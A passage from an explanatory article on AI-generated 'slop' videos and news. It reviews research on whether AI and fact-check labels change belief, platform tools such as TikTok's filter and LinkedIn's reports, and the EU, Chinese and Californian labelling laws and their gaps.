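When labels are this rare, a viewer can infer very little from a missing one. If 200 of the 1,000 clips in a feed are AI-made and platforms label 16.5% of those, an unlabelled clip still has a 17% chance of being AI-made, down from 20%. If they label 67%, the chance falls to about 8%.

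Some labels are also optional. Instagram has tested a voluntary "AI creator" badge for whole accounts, which doesn't affect how widely their posts spread, according to Fstoppers' *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All*. Accounts that want to hide their use of AI have no reason to accept it. YouTube is working on AI labels for its children's app but has given no release date (Fortune, 2026). These labels will mostly have to help parents, since toddlers can't read them.

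### Whether labels change what people believe

Labels that call a claim false work fairly well. In the studies of repetition that Ye and colleagues combined, they roughly cancelled the extra belief that repetition adds. An "AI-generated" label had about a third as large an effect as a "false" label in experiments that Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2024. Nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain saw news headlines with and without labels. The AI label lowered belief in both true and false headlines, whether a person or a machine had written them.

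An AI label makes people slightly more doubtful of everything that carries it. This helps if most AI-made items in a feed are false, but does harm if most are accurate. If a health charity disclosed that it used AI to translate sound advice, some readers would be less likely to believe it. A fraudster could avoid that doubt by not disclosing the use of AI.

Labelling only some false content may also make unlabelled falsehoods more believable. In an experiment published in 2020 by Gordon Pennycook and three colleagues, over 5,000 Americans judged headlines, and some saw warnings on a portion of the false ones. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them, but participants who saw them rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. They apparently assumed that somebody had checked the unmarked headlines. This increase in belief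 disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified.

That experiment used fact-check warnings, and AI labels may not work the same way. If they do, a platform that labels one in six AI-made falsehoods could make the other five seem more credible. Marking genuine photographs with provenance data from the camera might prevent this, much as labeling headlines as verified did in the experiment, but few photographs carry that data yet.

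### What viewers can do

TikTok introduced a setting in November 2025 that lets people ask for less AI-generated content. It can only reduce the videos that TikTok recognises as AI-generated. If 590 of 1,000 videos were AI-made, the proportion Kapwing found on its new account, and TikTok recognised a third of them, filtering all of those out would still leave a feed that was 49% AI. The setting could work better than this, because platforms sometimes use provenance data internally without showing a label.

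LinkedIn relies on its users to spot slop. They have filed more than a million reports through its report button, and the reach of slop posts has reportedly fallen by 40%. The button may explain only part of that fall, as LinkedIn can change its ranking at any time. People can also abuse reports to target a rival or an opinion they dislike. Halprin says that the number of complaints about a video does not affect YouTube's payment decisions.

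Corrections reduce false beliefs among people who read them. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, a correction halved belief in false headlines with AI-made pictures. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood reported in 2021 that fact-checks in Argentina, Britain, Nigeria and South Africa reduced false beliefs by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale. Most of the effects were still measurable more than two weeks later. Seeing the false claims had raised belief by less than 0.07 points, so one correction more than reversed the effect of seeing a claim once. However, people seldom see corrections in their feeds, and they may see the same false claim repeatedly.

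Teaching people to judge news has smaller effects, which fade. In 2020, a team led by Andrew Guess tested Facebook's short list of tips for spotting false news. The tips widened the gap between people's belief in mainstream and false headlines by 26.5% in the United States and by 17.5% among highly educated people online in India. Several weeks later, the effect was still detectable in the American group but not in the Indian one. The tips had no effect in a third sample, from a largely rural part of northern India. This is worrying for the audience for slop, because the people with the least internet experience gained the least.

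None of these studies used realistic AI video. Lessons on spotting visual flaws, such as extra fingers, go out of date whenever generators improve. Advice to check who published something should last longer, and it would also work against videos made with hired actors.

### The law

Governments have concentrated on making AI content recognisable.

| Rule | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
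| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | AI companies mark their tools' output so that software can recognise it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for tools already on the market |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Users of the tools label deepfakes and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | The largest platforms assess and reduce risks to public debate | Already in force, with a disinformation code since 1 July 2025 |
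| China's labelling measures | AI services add visible and hidden labels, and platforms look for unlabelled AI content | 1 September 2025 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large AI companies provide free detection tools for pictures, video and sound | 2 August 2026, with duties for platforms and device makers in 2027 and 2028 |

Companies that make AI tools must mark the output, and those who use the tools must label it, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Companies that fail to mark their output face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The EU is still writing common technical standards for the marks (凤凰网, *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*, 2026, a Chinese news report). Older tools did not have to comply until 2 December, so nobody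 can yet measure whether the marking duty reduces deception.

The labelling rules have gaps. The law firm Reed Smith notes that pictures and deepfakes from before 2 August need no label, so they can keep circulating without one. According to Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, an AI-written article needs no label if an editor takes responsibility for it after a substantive human review. A content farm might claim such a review, and a regulator would have to show that it never happened. Net Influencer points out that it is also unclear how far the duties apply to individual creators who use somebody else's AI tool.

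California's law applies to AI systems with more than one million monthly users. The state delayed it from January to August 2026, and only public authorities can enforce it, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). LegiList's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) notes that the requirement to provide detection tools does not cover text, so it does not apply to AI-written news sites. Early compliance was poor. In August, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS checked 13 AI companies and found that seven had no public detector. Only one of the available tools recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

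China requires the most of platforms. They must check each upload for hidden labels, a user declaration and technical traces of AI, then tell viewers whether the item is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being AI-generated. The measures also forbid people to delete or forge labels. This closes some of the gaps in the European approach, but the same government decides which claims may circulate, so an official "suspected" tag could be used to discredit an inconvenient video.

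Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act oblige platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and DFRLab argues that the articles could cover undisclosed AI war news. Platforms must also be open about how their recommendation systems work, but they don't have to remove everything false. So far the act may have been most useful for making platforms release data, though even that is slow. When Science Feedback asked six platforms for a random sample of public posts, only LinkedIn supplied one, while TikTok and YouTube offered access through their programming interfaces. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

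None of the labelling laws requires the content to be true. A fake bulletin about Mykolaiv with a correct AI label would comply with Article 50.

### Who else gets caught

A rule against behaving like a slop factory will also hit some honest businesses. A small company that makes history videos in six languages may use one template, one upload schedule and one office connection for all its channels. Fstoppers reports that the newsletter writer Jim Louderback worries software could mistake such efficiency for a slop network. It adds that a successful appeal doesn't restore the momentum a channel lost while it was offline. Mathur and colleagues say they set their thresholds high to protect legitimate AI artists, and targeted groups of accounts so that a lone creator trying new tools should be safe. This approach protects hobbyists better than it protects small studios that run several channels.

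Under YouTube's rule on AI personas, a retired doctor who is shy of cameras can't earn money from careful, accurate advice presented through an avatar. An actor who reads an AI-written script about a miracle remedy doesn't break this rule, although he may break others. YouTube presumably accepts this trade-off because fake doctors far outnumber real ones who use avatars, and because the real ones can still publish without payment.

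Denying payment is the mildest tool, and it suits cases where the platform is least sure of its judgment. Removal silences people, so mistakes do more harm. Labels don't restrict speech, but they make people less likely to believe accurate work too. The law makes some allowance for this. The European code has lighter labelling arrangements for satire and art, and the European Commission's guidelines exempt standard editing such as spelling and grammar correction.

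A rule against falsehood itself would cover the hired actors but not the doctor. It would also make a handful of companies the judges of political truth. They would have to decide too quickly to take much care, and some governments would pressure them. Facts about war, elections and crime are unsettled on the day people most want to know them, so a platform that removed every unconfirmed report would remove many true ones. The case for judging truth is much stronger when a claim is old, checkable and dangerous, such as the claim that a capsule repairs the liver. A fact-checker needs to debunk that only once, and software can then look for copies.
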